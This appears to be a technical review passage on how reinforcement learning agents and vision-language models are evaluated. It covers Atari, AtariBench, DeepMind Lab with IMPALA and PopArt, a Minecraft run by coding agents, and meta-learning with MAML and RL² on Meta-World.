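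The agent that learned from pixels scored 0.69. Both agents with ordinary coordinates scored lower, despite having exact positions. The transformer's score doubled when the player's position was subtracted from the coordinates, which added no new information about the game. A comparison between pixels and an object list therefore depends heavily on how the list is written, and can't by itself measure how much having to see lowers an agent's score. The relative list also needs someone to specify which object is the player, which the pixel agent has to work out.

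Object information seems to help more reliably when training is short. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds object features to DreamerV3 and STORM on Atari 100k and reports clearly better overall results than the original agents.

With only two hours of play, an agent has few rewards to learn its filters from, so ready-made object features spare it much of that learning. The features came from existing vision models, and those that tracked position helped more than those designed to classify objects. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that agents needed less experience to learn when given object maps along with the pixels.

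Training from pixels also takes more computing time. In JAXtari, 100 million steps of PPO training took 32 minutes on average from images and 8 minutes from object lists, partly because the software could skip drawing the screen when it used object lists.

An agent can score highly from raw pixels without using the relevant information in them. In a game without randomness, an algorithm called the Brute could score well by repeating memorised moves. Other agents rely on cues that stop working when the game changes slightly.

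The standard version of Meta-World doesn't test vision. The agent receives 39 numbers, which McLean and colleagues describe, and these are in effect a list of exact object positions. A robot in a real kitchen would have to get those positions from a camera or other sensors. A success rate of 90 per cent there shows how well the agent can move the arm once it has the positions.

### Vision-language models at the controls

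A vision-language model (VLM) has already learned to recognise objects, so researchers can show it an Atari screen, explain the controls and ask for the next move without training it on the game.

Baghel and Chopra used this set-up in March 2026 to test whether poor vision was holding such models back. They gave three older models either the screen image alone or the image with exact object positions from OCAtari. In Breakout, adding the positions raised the score of Claude 4 Sonnet from 0 to 12, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 7 to 12 and of GPT-4o from 7.5 to 13. All three models also improved in Pong and Space Invaders. When given the positions without the image, the models scored 0, 3 and 0 in Breakout, so the positions alone were not enough. Each result comes from only two runs of 600 frames, but the gains from adding positions to the image were consistent.

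The models could also write their own object lists before choosing a move. This helped Claude 4 Sonnet, which located objects fairly well. GPT-4o missed or misplaced most objects, and its Space Invaders score fell from 130 to 65.

### AtariBench

In November 2026, Fu, Huo and colleagues published *AtariBench*, a larger test of newer models. It covers 20 games: 11 shooters, three sports games, four action games and two maze games. The researchers chose games that depend on movement and a person could understand from a 30-second clip.

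Each model setting played ten 30-second runs of every game, and games that ended early restarted immediately. The game paused while the model generated its response, and sticky actions were off. At each turn, the model received instructions, the current image, its three most recent turns and the last three turns that earned a reward. It then wrote brief reasoning and chose one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second.

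Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the VLMs, and random play was near the bottom. Fu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning agents that other researchers had trained separately for each game. These agents were available for 16 of the 20 games and ranked first on 14 of those.

To find out where the VLMs went wrong, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about images from ten of the games. Perception questions asked about a single image, such as how many yellow fish it contained. Motion questions showed a sequence and asked, for example, which way a fish was swimming. Decision questions asked for the best next move. There were 60 questions, counting two wordings of each decision question, and each model answered every question five times.

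| Model and reasoning setting | Perception | Motion | Decision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 88% | 51% | 48% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on | 85% | 47% | 65% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 98% | 64% | 88% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 99% | 63% | 82% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80.0% |
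| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 91% | 73% | 83% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low | 61% | 65% | 65% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% | 68.0% |

Across the models in the main comparison, scores ranged from 61 to 100 per cent on perception and from 47 to 74 per cent on motion. Some motion questions had only two answers, so guessing would get half of those right. Most models were clearly better at identifying what was in an image than where it was going. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored slightly higher on motion.

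These results already look dated. Fu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to help analyse the other models' mistakes, and first checked it on the same questions. It scored 88 per cent on perception, 93 per cent on motion and 98 per cent on decisions, so the weakness in motion had largely disappeared on these questions. AtariBench gives no game scores for GPT-5.6-Sol, so it doesn't show whether the model also plays better. The models that did play also predate the strongest ones of December 2026.

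### Old images and longer reasoning

The history in the prompt can lead a model to treat something that used to be true as if it were still true, an error Fu and colleagues call temporal misgrounding. In Freeway, for example, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as being to the right of the chicken, as it was in an earlier image, when the car had already passed to the left.

They tested the explanation on 28 cases in which a model had made a mistake about relative positions. When they asked again with the full history, the answer still contained such a mistake in 11 cases, compared with three when they included only the current image. The sample is small, but the difference supports the idea that old images can mislead a model. Removing them isn't a general solution, because a single image doesn't show which way anything is moving.

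More reasoning did not reliably help. Of the five models in the table, three scored lower overall on the higher setting and two scored higher. The differences were 2 to 4.3 percentage points, or one to three questions, so they are weak evidence in either direction. Higher settings didn't consistently improve the game scores either.

A possible reason is that extra reasoning starts from the same misreading of the screen. GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed 50 failed turns by GPT-5.4 at each setting. At the high setting, 37 failures began with a mistake about the state of the game, such as the ball's direction, and three came from bad plans based on a correct reading. At the low setting, the numbers were 29 and 12. At both settings, about 70 per cent of the misreadings led to a bad action. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often either setting fails.

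### What the pause and the prompt change

The pause gives VLMs a large advantage over playing in real time. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 140 calls for each 30-second run, so it would have had to answer each call in about a fifth of a second to keep up with a running game. The 200 runs totaled 100 minutes of play and cost an estimated $522. The game-specific agents use much smaller networks and don't need the pause, yet they won most of the games.

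The game-specific agents had a different advantage, since they had trained on these games and the VLMs had not. The ranking shows that the game-specific agents play better, but not how much of the gap is due to vision and how much to practice. With sticky actions off, some of their skill could also be memorised timing, which AtariBench doesn't test for.

One way to avoid the pause is to have the model write a program that plays the game. Tong, Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, tested this on 16 games in November 2026 and found that even strong models struggled. The test then measures programming ability as well as the ability to read the screen. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), a language model's Atari programs receive a list of objects instead of pixels, so the task doesn't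 involve vision.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that writes the prompts and turns the model's answers into joystick moves. Fu and colleagues kept theirs simple and the same for every model, which makes the models easier to compare but doesn't show the best that each can do. They tested several changes:

- Without text messages about points and lost lives, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average in Breakout fell from 2.3 to 1.5, partly because it sometimes failed to serve a new ball. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change in any of the four games tested.
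- When the prompt contained the whole history of the run, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing in 49 per cent of its later turns in Breakout, compared with under 1 per cent in the standard format.
- When Gemini 3 Flash had to choose one action at a time, its Breakout average rose from 3.7 to 4.6. Most other combinations of model and game showed no clear difference.

Image size may also affect perception. AtariBench shows the screen at its original 210 × 160 pixels. Baghel and Chopra found that Claude 4 Sonnet was much better at locating objects in enlarged images, although enlarging an image adds no information. Its average detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented objects, rose from 0.31 at the original size to 0.68 at 1280 × 720. Small images could therefore cause some of the perception errors in AtariBench, particularly for Claude Opus 4.6, but Fu and colleagues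 did not test other sizes.

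## Partial observation and memory in DeepMind Lab

The last four images usually give an Atari agent enough information to choose its next move. In DeepMind Lab, the right move may depend on something the agent saw half a minute ago and can no longer see.

### Two junctions that look the same

Suppose a corridor leads to a T-junction where the agent must turn left to reach the goal. Further on, it must turn right at a second T-junction. A wrong turn at either junction leads to a dead end. The two junctions have the same walls and lighting, so the agent's camera image is identical at both.

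A policy that uses only the current image has to treat the two junctions alike. If it turns left with probability p, its chance of choosing correctly at both is p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent (when p is 0.5). An agent with memory can succeed every time by remembering only whether it has already passed a junction.

Stacking the last four images doesn't solve this, because they cover only a fifth of a second and the trip between the junctions takes much longer. Agents for DeepMind Lab therefore usually include a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It keeps a set of numbers, called its state, which it updates with each new image and carries over to the next step.

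Such an agent can store information in two places. The network's weights change only through training, so they suit facts that hold in every episode. The LSTM's state changes at every step, so it can hold facts about the current episode. The maze levels that Beattie and colleagues released in 2016 differ in how much they demand of each:

- **Fixed maze, fixed goal.** Only the starting position changes. The weights can hold both the layout and the goal's location, but the agent may still need memory to work out where it is.
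- **Fixed maze, moving goal.** The goal is in a new place in each episode. The weights can hold the layout, but the goal's location has to go into the state.
- **New maze every episode.** The layout and the goal's location both have to go into the state.

### Finding a goal again

In the levels with a new maze every episode, the agent tries to reach the goal as many times as it can before time runs out. A typical episode goes like this:

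1. The agent starts in an unfamiliar maze and searches. To search well, it has to remember which corridors it has already tried.
2. It reaches the goal and receives a reward. The level then moves it to another part of the maze.
3. The new view may resemble several places, so the agent moves until it sees something that tells it where it is.
4. It returns to the goal by the shortest route it knows, and the cycle repeats.

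Suppose the first search takes 30 seconds and a direct trip back takes 6. In a 90-second episode, an agent that remembers the goal's location can reach it 11 times, while one that has to search again each time reaches it about 3 times.

The score in such a level therefore depends heavily on memory, but also on how fast the agent moves and how well it searches. Researchers can partly separate these factors by comparing the time to the first find with the times to later ones in the same episode. An agent with memory should speed up after the first find, while a fast agent without memory would be quick throughout.

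### The 30 levels

A level designer can draw a simple maze as a text file, in which an asterisk marks a piece of wall and the letter P marks a starting point. A Lua script then adds the rewards, objects and opponents. DMLab-30 includes 30 levels built on DeepMind Lab, and their names fall into seven families.

In the eight exploration levels, the agent has to find goals or objects in mazes, some with obstructed routes. The five "rooms" levels include collecting the right objects, solving a key-and-door puzzle, and a version of the water maze, a classic test in which a rat has to find its way back to a hidden platform. Four levels use written language, four are laser tag against one or three opponents, and three involve foraging in natural-looking terrain. In the two "skymaze" levels, the agent has to plan a path on which some moves are irreversible.

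The last four levels come from Psychlab, a set of experiments borrowed from cognitive psychology. Psychlab places a screen inside the 3D world, and the agent answers by turning its gaze to part of it. In continuous recognition, the agent sees a series of pictures and has to indicate whether each one has appeared before. In sequential comparison, it has to indicate whether two displays shown one after the other match. The other two levels involve finding an odd item in a display and learning which response goes with which picture.

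### IMPALA: one agent for all the levels

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on all 30 levels at once using IMPALA (Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture). Many copies of the agent, called actors, play the levels in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network. A fixed number of actors play each level. The network doesn't receive the level's name, so it has to infer the task from what it observes.

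The main measure was the mean human-normalised score, with each level's score capped at 100 per cent. For comparison, the team trained a separate agent on each of the 30 levels, using the same kind of network.

| Agent | Mean capped score |
|---|---|
| A3C, an earlier method, one agent for all levels | 23.8% |
| IMPALA, 30 separate agents | 44.5% |
| IMPALA, one agent for all levels | 46.5% |
| IMPALA, one agent, settings tuned during training | 49.4% |

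Espeholt and colleagues emphasise the gap between 44.5 and 49.4 per cent as a sign of positive transfer, meaning that practice on one level helps on another. But the 49.4 per cent agent had the advantage of population-based training, which runs 24 copies of the agent and adjusts settings such as the learning rate as they train. Without it, the gap is 2 percentage points. The table also reports only the best score for each design, so it's hard to say whether a gap that small is real.

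The evidence for transfer is better at the level of families. The paper gives the raw scores for every level, and averaging the capped scores by family produces this:

| Family | Levels | 30 separate agents | One agent (49.4% version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 8 | 56% | 72% |
| Rooms | 5 | 41% | 39% |
| Language | 4 | 58% | 82% |
| Laser tag | 4 | 15% | 19% |
| Foraging | 3 | 86% | 50% |
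| Skymaze | 2 | 25% | 38% |
| Psychology | 4 | 20% | 19% |

The single agent did better than the separate agents on 19 levels and worse on 8, with 3 ties. It did better on all eight exploration levels and all four language levels, where skills such as searching a maze or understanding a word can carry over from one level to another. In laser tag, the separate agents learned essentially nothing on three of the four levels. Hits were probably too rare on those levels for an agent to learn from, but the single agent could also practise on the easier level, which had three opponents in a small arena.

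The single agent did worse than the specialists on all three foraging levels. The largest drop, from 94 to 29 per cent, was on a level with a fixed map. A specialist can store one map in its weights, but a network shared by 30 levels may have too little capacity or practice to do the same.

An average score on a psychology level can be a poor measure of memory. On continuous recognition, both agents scored 29.9 points and the human scored 58.3, which puts the agents at about 51 per cent on the normalised scale. Each picture is either old or new, so an agent with no memory could get roughly that score by answering every time and guessing. Random play scores only 0.2 because an agent pressing buttons at random rarely completes an answer.

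Both agents scored 0 on sequential comparison, but the cause may have been their limited set of actions rather than their memory. DeepMind Lab accepts seven numbers as an action, two of which turn the camera. Researchers usually reduce this to a short list of options, and IMPALA's nine options did not include looking up or down. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues later pointed out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) that a few of the psychology levels require looking up or down.

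### How the off-policy correction works

IMPALA is fast because its actors keep collecting experience while the learner updates the policy. As a result, the learner may have updated its policy several times by the time an actor's experience arrives. Learning about one policy from the actions of another is called off-policy learning, and without a correction it makes the learner's value estimates for its current policy inaccurate.

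The correction, called V-trace, compares the two policies. Write μ for the policy the actor used and π for the learner's current one. For each action, V-trace computes a weight:

wₜ = the smaller of 1 and π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

If the actor turned left with probability 0.5 and the learner would now do so with probability 0.25, the weight is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the learner's probability is instead 0.75, the ratio is 1.5, and V-trace caps the weight at 1.

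The learner also computes how much better or worse each step turned out than it had estimated:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then combines these surprises into a new target for the value of the first state:

target = V(s₀) + w₀δ₀ + γw₀w₁δ₁ + γ²w₀w₁w₂δ₂ + …

An action that the current policy would rarely take therefore reduces the influence of everything after it. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary multi-step return. Capping the weights at 1 keeps a few unusual actions from dominating an update, but it also introduces some bias, because the resulting values are for a policy somewhere between π and μ.

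Espeholt and colleagues tested V-trace by training separate agents on five levels. In a small maze where the agent had to find goals, the average score was 229 with V-trace and 95 without any correction. In the key-and-door puzzle the scores were closer, 33 with V-trace and 29 without correction. A simpler correction, which weights only the policy update, did slightly better than V-trace on two of the five levels. When half of each training batch came from older, stored experience, V-trace was best on four of the five.

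V-trace doesn't improve the agent's memory. In the PopArt experiments, which used the IMPALA design, the learner trained on stretches of 100 steps, or 400 frames, which last less than 7 seconds at 60 frames a second. Gradients flow back through the LSTM only within a stretch, so they can't directly train the agent to store a landmark it will need 30 seconds later. The value estimate at the end of each stretch can provide some of that training signal, but less directly.

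### Where the later gains came from

Hessel and colleagues raised the score on DMLab-30 to 72.8 per cent without changing the agent's memory. They first replaced the agent's nine actions with 15, adding up-and-down camera movements and both smaller and larger turns. The smaller turns help with aiming in laser tag. The new set of actions alone brought IMPALA to 58.4 per cent, so about 9 points of its earlier shortfall came from a poor choice of controls.

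Researchers then added PopArt, a method for balancing levels whose returns differ greatly in size, to IMPALA. The human reference score is about 390 points on one language level and about 19 on two of the laser-tag levels. IMPALA's updates grow with the size of the return, so a level with large or frequent rewards can dominate training. Limiting the size of each reward doesn't prevent this, because some levels give rewards more often.

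PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns on each level (this μ is unrelated to the actor's policy in V-trace). The network learns to predict the normalised return, (G − μ)/σ, so each level has a similar influence on the updates. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also rescales the network's last layer so that the change doesn't alter the unnormalised value predictions the network has already learned.

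Across three repetitions of the experiment, the worst PopArt agent was better than the best IMPALA agent. On Atari, where one agent learned all 57 games, PopArt raised the median human-normalised score from about 60 to 111 per cent. A version with separate value predictions for each game but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain didn't come from the extra network outputs.

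Adding pixel control also taught the network how its actions could change different parts of the image. The agent then matched PopArt's final score after about 2 billion frames instead of 10 billion, and needed less than a tenth of the data to match the improved IMPALA.

The score on DMLab-30 tripled from 23.8 per cent with A3C to 72.8 per cent with PopArt, and the agents used an LSTM throughout. The gain came from faster processing of experience, better tuning, more suitable controls and updates balanced across tasks, so a rising score on a suite that requires memory is not evidence of better memory.

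Later agents changed the memory or the way it learns. R2D2, which Steven Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019, trains an LSTM on stored sequences. The memory states saved with those sequences go out of date as the network changes, so R2D2 runs the network over the first part of each sequence to refresh the state before learning from the rest. Emilio Parisotto and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a transformer, which can look back directly at earlier steps instead of compressing them into one state. On DMLab-30, their version beat an LSTM trained with the same learning algorithm, which is more direct evidence about memory than a comparison of two different agents.

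DreamerV3 reached scores comparable to IMPALA's with about a tenth of the experience. Its model of the environment includes a recurrent state that can act as memory, but practising inside that model could explain the gain just as well. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would need to change only the memory while keeping the learning method, number of frames and network size the same, and check that the gain appears mainly on levels that require memory.

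### New mazes from the same generator

In the levels that generate a new maze for each episode, the same script produces the training and test mazes, so their sizes, objects and wall styles come from the same range. The test therefore measures whether an agent can handle new mazes like those it trained on.

Only two of the 30 levels have separate versions for training and testing, so only these two test generalisation to held-out versions. IMPALA's average over all 30 levels fell from 60.6 per cent on the training set to 58.4 per cent on the test set. If its scores on the other 28 levels stayed the same, its scores on these two must have fallen by about 33 points on average. The corresponding drop for PopArt is about 10 points. Averaging over all 30 levels makes these drops look much smaller.

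DeepMind later added stricter tests. DeepMind's *Releases*, the platform's change log, lists a memory suite from 2019 and 2020 with separate training and held-out levels. Most of its tasks have held-out tests for both interpolation (settings within the training range) and extrapolation (settings beyond it). For instance, an agent might remember pictures over the delays it trained on but fail when the delay is longer.

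Memory Maze, a separate project, tests memory more directly. According to its instructions, reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the agent has to find coloured objects in a random maze, and the colour of the image's border shows which one to find next. The objects stay in place for the whole episode, so the agent benefits from remembering those it passed while looking for something else.

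### Speed, physics and current use

DeepMind Lab is slow compared with Atari. On a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, Beattie and colleagues measured just under 1,000 frames a second at a resolution of 84 × 84, and about 200 on the same level without the card. At 1,000 frames a second, the 10 billion frames in a typical DMLab-30 experiment would take about 116 days. Espeholt and colleagues reached 250,000 frames a second with 500 processors, which few university groups could afford.

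Generating levels also takes time. In May 2018, DeepMind limited the skymaze levels to 100,000 layouts so that computers could reuse stored copies instead of building each one again. Researchers can also avoid this delay by training models on recorded experience. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue includes recordings from five DeepMind Lab levels, recommended for research on large models with memory. Training on recordings is a different test, though, because the model can't try its own actions.

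DeepMind eventually found the platform too restrictive. In *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*, Ward, Bolt and colleagues (2020) praised it for research on navigation and for psychology experiments, but called it "limited to first-person perspectives and primitive physics". They argued that these limits confine it to a narrow range of experiments and make it less suitable for evaluating general intelligence. The team was presenting its own replacement, based on the commercial game engine Unity, and so had a reason to stress the older platform's faults. Still, the criticism is fair, because an agent in DeepMind Lab is always a floating orb that moves, looks and tags. In one of the Unity tasks, the agent places blocks and the simulator then rolls a ball over them to determine where it ends up.

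The Unity team also acknowledged that specialised engines make it easier for an agent to transfer what it learns between tasks, because the world always looks and behaves in a similar way. This may partly explain why IMPALA's single agent did comparatively well on DMLab-30.

Another weakness is that DeepMind designed the DMLab-30 levels itself and introduced them together with IMPALA. The levels therefore lack the protection against experimenters' bias that commercial Atari games offered, though this doesn't mean that they favour IMPALA.

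DeepMind Lab now seems to get little maintenance. In a May 2024 copy of the change log, the latest release dates from December 2020. In July 2026, the installation guide from Beattie and colleagues still listed Python 2.7 and offered only source code, with build rules for Linux. This evidence doesn't show how many people use the platform, and researchers can still use its levels for controlled tests of memory.

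### ViZDoom, Obstacle Tower and Minecraft

Other 3D platforms test some of the same abilities. ViZDoom (2016) uses the engine of the 1993 shooting game Doom. Its simpler graphics need less computing power, and researchers can build their own scenarios, including mazes with randomised wall textures. Beattie and colleagues considered DeepMind Lab's graphics richer and its physics more natural. Agents in DeepMind Lab can also aim freely up and down.

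Obstacle Tower (2019), built with Unity, shows the character from behind. The agent climbs a tower of increasingly difficult floors with generated rooms, locked doors and puzzles. Its main addition is to keep some towers out of training and reserve them for testing.

Minecraft adds a world that the player can take apart and rebuild. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools, in that order. An agent has to remember where it left things and keep working towards a distant goal. MineRL released recordings of human players, and Video PreTraining learned to use the keyboard and mouse from online videos until it could make diamond tools. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds by reinforcement learning alone.

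### Beating Minecraft by writing programs

In October 2026, a team of AI agents completed Minecraft by defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind put four copies of its general-purpose coding agent into a newly generated world with that one objective. The agents divided the work among themselves and coordinated through the game's chat and shared notes. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. At list prices, the computation cost about $520.

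Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it through a software library called Mineflayer, and read the text that came back. The agents did not see the game. A program could, for example, walk the character to a set of coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The library provided the character's exact position and the identity of nearby blocks, including those hidden behind solid rock. A plug-in planned walking routes around obstacles.

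This interface removes most of the difficulty of navigating a maze. Two junctions that look the same have different coordinates, so an agent with exact coordinates can't confuse them. To return to a place, it only has to store three coordinates and request a route from the plug-in. In DeepMind Lab, the agent would have to recognise the place from images, keep track of its own movements and learn what to store.

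In Minecraft, an item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, the underground structure that contains the dragon's portal. One agent threw two of them from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated where their lines of flight crossed. The crossing point was 43 metres from the portal room, 1.3 kilometres from the team's village. This was good problem-solving, but it relied on exact positions, which a player looking at the screen would have to estimate.

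The run did require another kind of memory. The agents' working context filled up and had to be condensed, so they kept notes on coordinates, dangers and faults in their tools. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a crafting problem in Mineflayer, and all four later used the workaround, in a total of 655 programs. When another agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, two agents told a teammate where the items were and when they would vanish, and the teammate recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare.

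The result is strong evidence that such agents can plan, write code and recover from failure for more than a day. The model already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the result doesn't test whether it can learn a new game. It also comes from a single run on Easy difficulty, so it doesn't show how often the team would succeed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent had defeated the dragon on Normal difficulty in September, but with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. Faldor and colleagues gave their agents no such tools beyond the standard library, and they acknowledge that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

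## Parametric variation and new tasks in Meta-World

A new maze from DeepMind Lab's generator changes the layout but not the agent's task. Meta-World can also change the task, such as by requiring an agent to close a door when it has only practised opening one. A Meta-World score is hard to interpret without knowing what, if anything, was new to the agent in the test.

### Two kinds of variation

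Yu and colleagues define a task by its reward function, the object's starting position and the goal position. Parametric variation changes only the positions. In pick-place, for example, the arm lifts a puck and carries it to a target point. With 50 different goal positions, the reward function keeps the same form, and the versions differ only in a few coordinates.

Task variation changes the reward function and usually the object as well. In drawer-open, the arm has to catch a handle and pull it along a rail, so changing the coordinates in pick-place cannot turn it into drawer-open.

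Pick-place with 50 goal positions counts as 50 tasks under the formal definition, although most people would call it one. Reported success on "unseen tasks" may therefore mean only that the puck or the goal was in a new position.

Tasks can require more similar movements than their definitions suggest. Yu and colleagues point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block are almost the same task for some object positions. They varied the positions within every task partly to create such overlaps, hoping that skill at one task would carry over to others.

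### The task sets

The name of each set gives its purpose (MT for multi-task, ML for meta-learning) and its number of training tasks. This is how McLean and colleagues describe the sets in the current release:

| Set | Trains on | Tests on | Goal position shown | Task label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, MT25, MT50 | 10, 25 or 50 tasks | The same tasks | Yes | Yes |
| ML1 | One task, 50 sets of positions | The same task, new positions | No | Not needed |
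| ML10 | 10 tasks | 5 other tasks | No | No |
| ML25 | 25 tasks | Other tasks | No | No |
| ML45 | 45 tasks | 5 other tasks | No | No |

ML10 trains the agent on reach, push, pick-place, door-open, drawer-close, window-open, button-press, peg-insert, sweep and basketball. It tests the agent on five tasks held out from training: door-close, drawer-open, sweep-into, shelf-place and lever-pull. ML45 holds out a different five: locking a door, unlocking it, closing a box, putting the gripper into a hole and moving a puck between bins. The designers chose the training tasks to resemble the test tasks.

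McLean and colleagues added MT25 and ML25 in 2025 to save computing time. In their tests, training took about 12 hours on MT25 and about 25 hours on MT50. They picked 12 tasks that agents had solved in MT50 and 13 that agents had not.

The score on every set is the mean success rate over the test tasks, so each task counts equally. In the multi-task sets, the agent plays 50 scored episodes per task, one for each goal position. In the meta-learning sets, it first gets 10 episodes to adapt to each test task, then plays three scored episodes for each goal position. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) averages success over the last five rounds of training and notes that some earlier work reported the maximum instead, which favours agents with erratic scores.

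### MAML: starting parameters that adapt quickly

Most meta-learning methods tested on Meta-World build on one of two ideas. The first is to find starting parameters from which ordinary learning works fast. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, called their version MAML. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of training tasks.
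2. On each task, play a few episodes with the current parameters θ.
3. Use those episodes to take one learning step, which gives parameters adapted to that task: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). Here Lᵢ is minus the expected return on task i, and α sets the size of the step.
4. Play new episodes on each task with its adapted parameters θᵢ′.
5. Change the shared starting parameters so that the results of step 4 improve: θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is another step size.

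Step 5 must account for how a change in θ would alter the update in step 3, so it requires the gradient of a gradient. On a new task, the agent runs only steps 2 and 3.

A made-up example with one parameter shows how MAML differs from ordinary training on several tasks. Suppose the loss is θ² on task A and 4(θ − 10)² on task B. Training on both together settles at θ = 8, close to B's best value, because the same error produces four times as much loss on B. With α at 0.1, one learning step covers 80 per cent of the distance to the best value on B but only 20 per cent on A. MAML therefore starts at θ = 2, near the best value for the task that is slower to learn. Before adaptation, the total loss is 260 at θ = 2 and 80 at θ = 8. After one step on each task, it is 12.8 from θ = 2 and 41.6 from θ = 8.

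### RL²: learning within a memory

Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues proposed the other approach in *RL²* (2016). Their agent adapts by changing what it remembers, while its weights stay fixed. It uses a recurrent network, like the LSTM in the DeepMind Lab agents, and trains as follows:

1. Draw a task and play several episodes of it in a row (10 in the experiments by Yu and colleagues).
2. At every step, give the network the current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed and a signal for the end of an episode.
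3. Keep the memory when an episode ends, and clear it only when the task changes.
4. After the whole series, update the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes.

In a reaching task with a hidden goal, such an agent might move around in the first episode, notice where the reward rises, and then go straight there in the second. Nobody has to program this search. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent gets more reward over the series of episodes if it finds out quickly what the task is, so training favours useful exploration.

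RL² is short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow learning changes the weights during training, and the fast learning changes the memory within a few episodes. At test time the weights are fixed, so RL² can adapt only in the ways it learned during training. MAML can in principle keep learning through further weight updates, but it starts with only a small amount of experience on each new task.

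### Results on the held-out tasks

Yu and colleagues tested both methods and a third, PEARL, which turns an agent's experience into a short numerical description of the task and gives that to the policy. These are the average success rates in the 2021 revision of their paper:

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
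| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| PEARL | 43% | 0% | 11% | 30% |

Even the training tasks were hard to learn together. RL² scored best on them but came second on the held-out tasks of ML10 and last on those of ML45. MAML did better on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks in both sets, probably because some of the held-out tasks are easy. The paper is inconsistent about ML10. According to a caption in its appendix, RL² overtakes MAML on the held-out tasks with more training, but in the table, MAML is 26 points ahead.

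McLean and colleagues reran MAML and RL² with 10 seeds per method and reported the interquartile mean with 95 per cent confidence intervals. With the current reward functions, they found no statistically significant difference between the two methods on either set, so the large gap on ML10 in the original table is not good evidence that MAML generalises better. They presented the results as learning curves and described overall performance as modest.

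MAML performed about equally well whichever size of task set it trained on. This is disappointing because ML45 was designed mainly on the expectation that training on more varied tasks would make new ones easier.

The comparison is flawed, though, because ML10 and ML45 hold out different tasks. If locking doors and closing boxes is harder than closing doors, that difference could hide a benefit from the extra training tasks. Door-close, a held-out task in ML10, is a training task in ML45. A clean experiment would keep the test tasks fixed and change only the number of training tasks.

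In a much simpler setting, variety clearly helps. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues used a grid in which they could rearrange the cells and assign new rewards as often as they liked (*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Training an RL²-style agent on more layouts or more reward functions improved its performance on new combinations, but closing the gap between training and test performance required a wide range of both. Every combination follows the same rules, so the variation resembles new positions more than new tasks. The result suggests that 45 tasks may be too few, but it can't show how many would be enough.

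### Why success on ML1 does not carry over to ML10

According to McLean and colleagues, meta-learning methods struggle much less with ML1 than with ML10 and ML45, and some recent work has concentrated on ML1. The sets differ in more than difficulty, because ML1 requires an agent to adapt to new object and goal positions within one task, while ML10 and ML45 require it to adapt to new tasks.

In ML1, an agent is tested on the task it trained on, but with new goal positions. An agent trained on pick-place can already grasp and carry the puck, and only has to find the goal. The reward rises as the puck gets closer to the goal, so a few episodes can be enough to find it. The 50 training positions also cover a small area of the table, so a new position is usually close to one the agent has practised.

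In ML10, the agent also has to find out what the task is. The observation gives an object's position but neither its name nor the goal, so at first a lever can look much like a puck in the same place. Even if the agent works out from the rewards that the object should move, it may never have learned the movement a lever requires. A new position falls within the range of the 50 training positions, but the ten training tasks don't cover lever-pull in the same way.

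RL² and MAML are better suited to parametric variation than to new tasks. RL² can store a goal position in its memory during a few episodes, but its weights must already contain a policy that uses it. MAML's learning step can adjust an existing movement more easily than it can create a new one from a few attempts.

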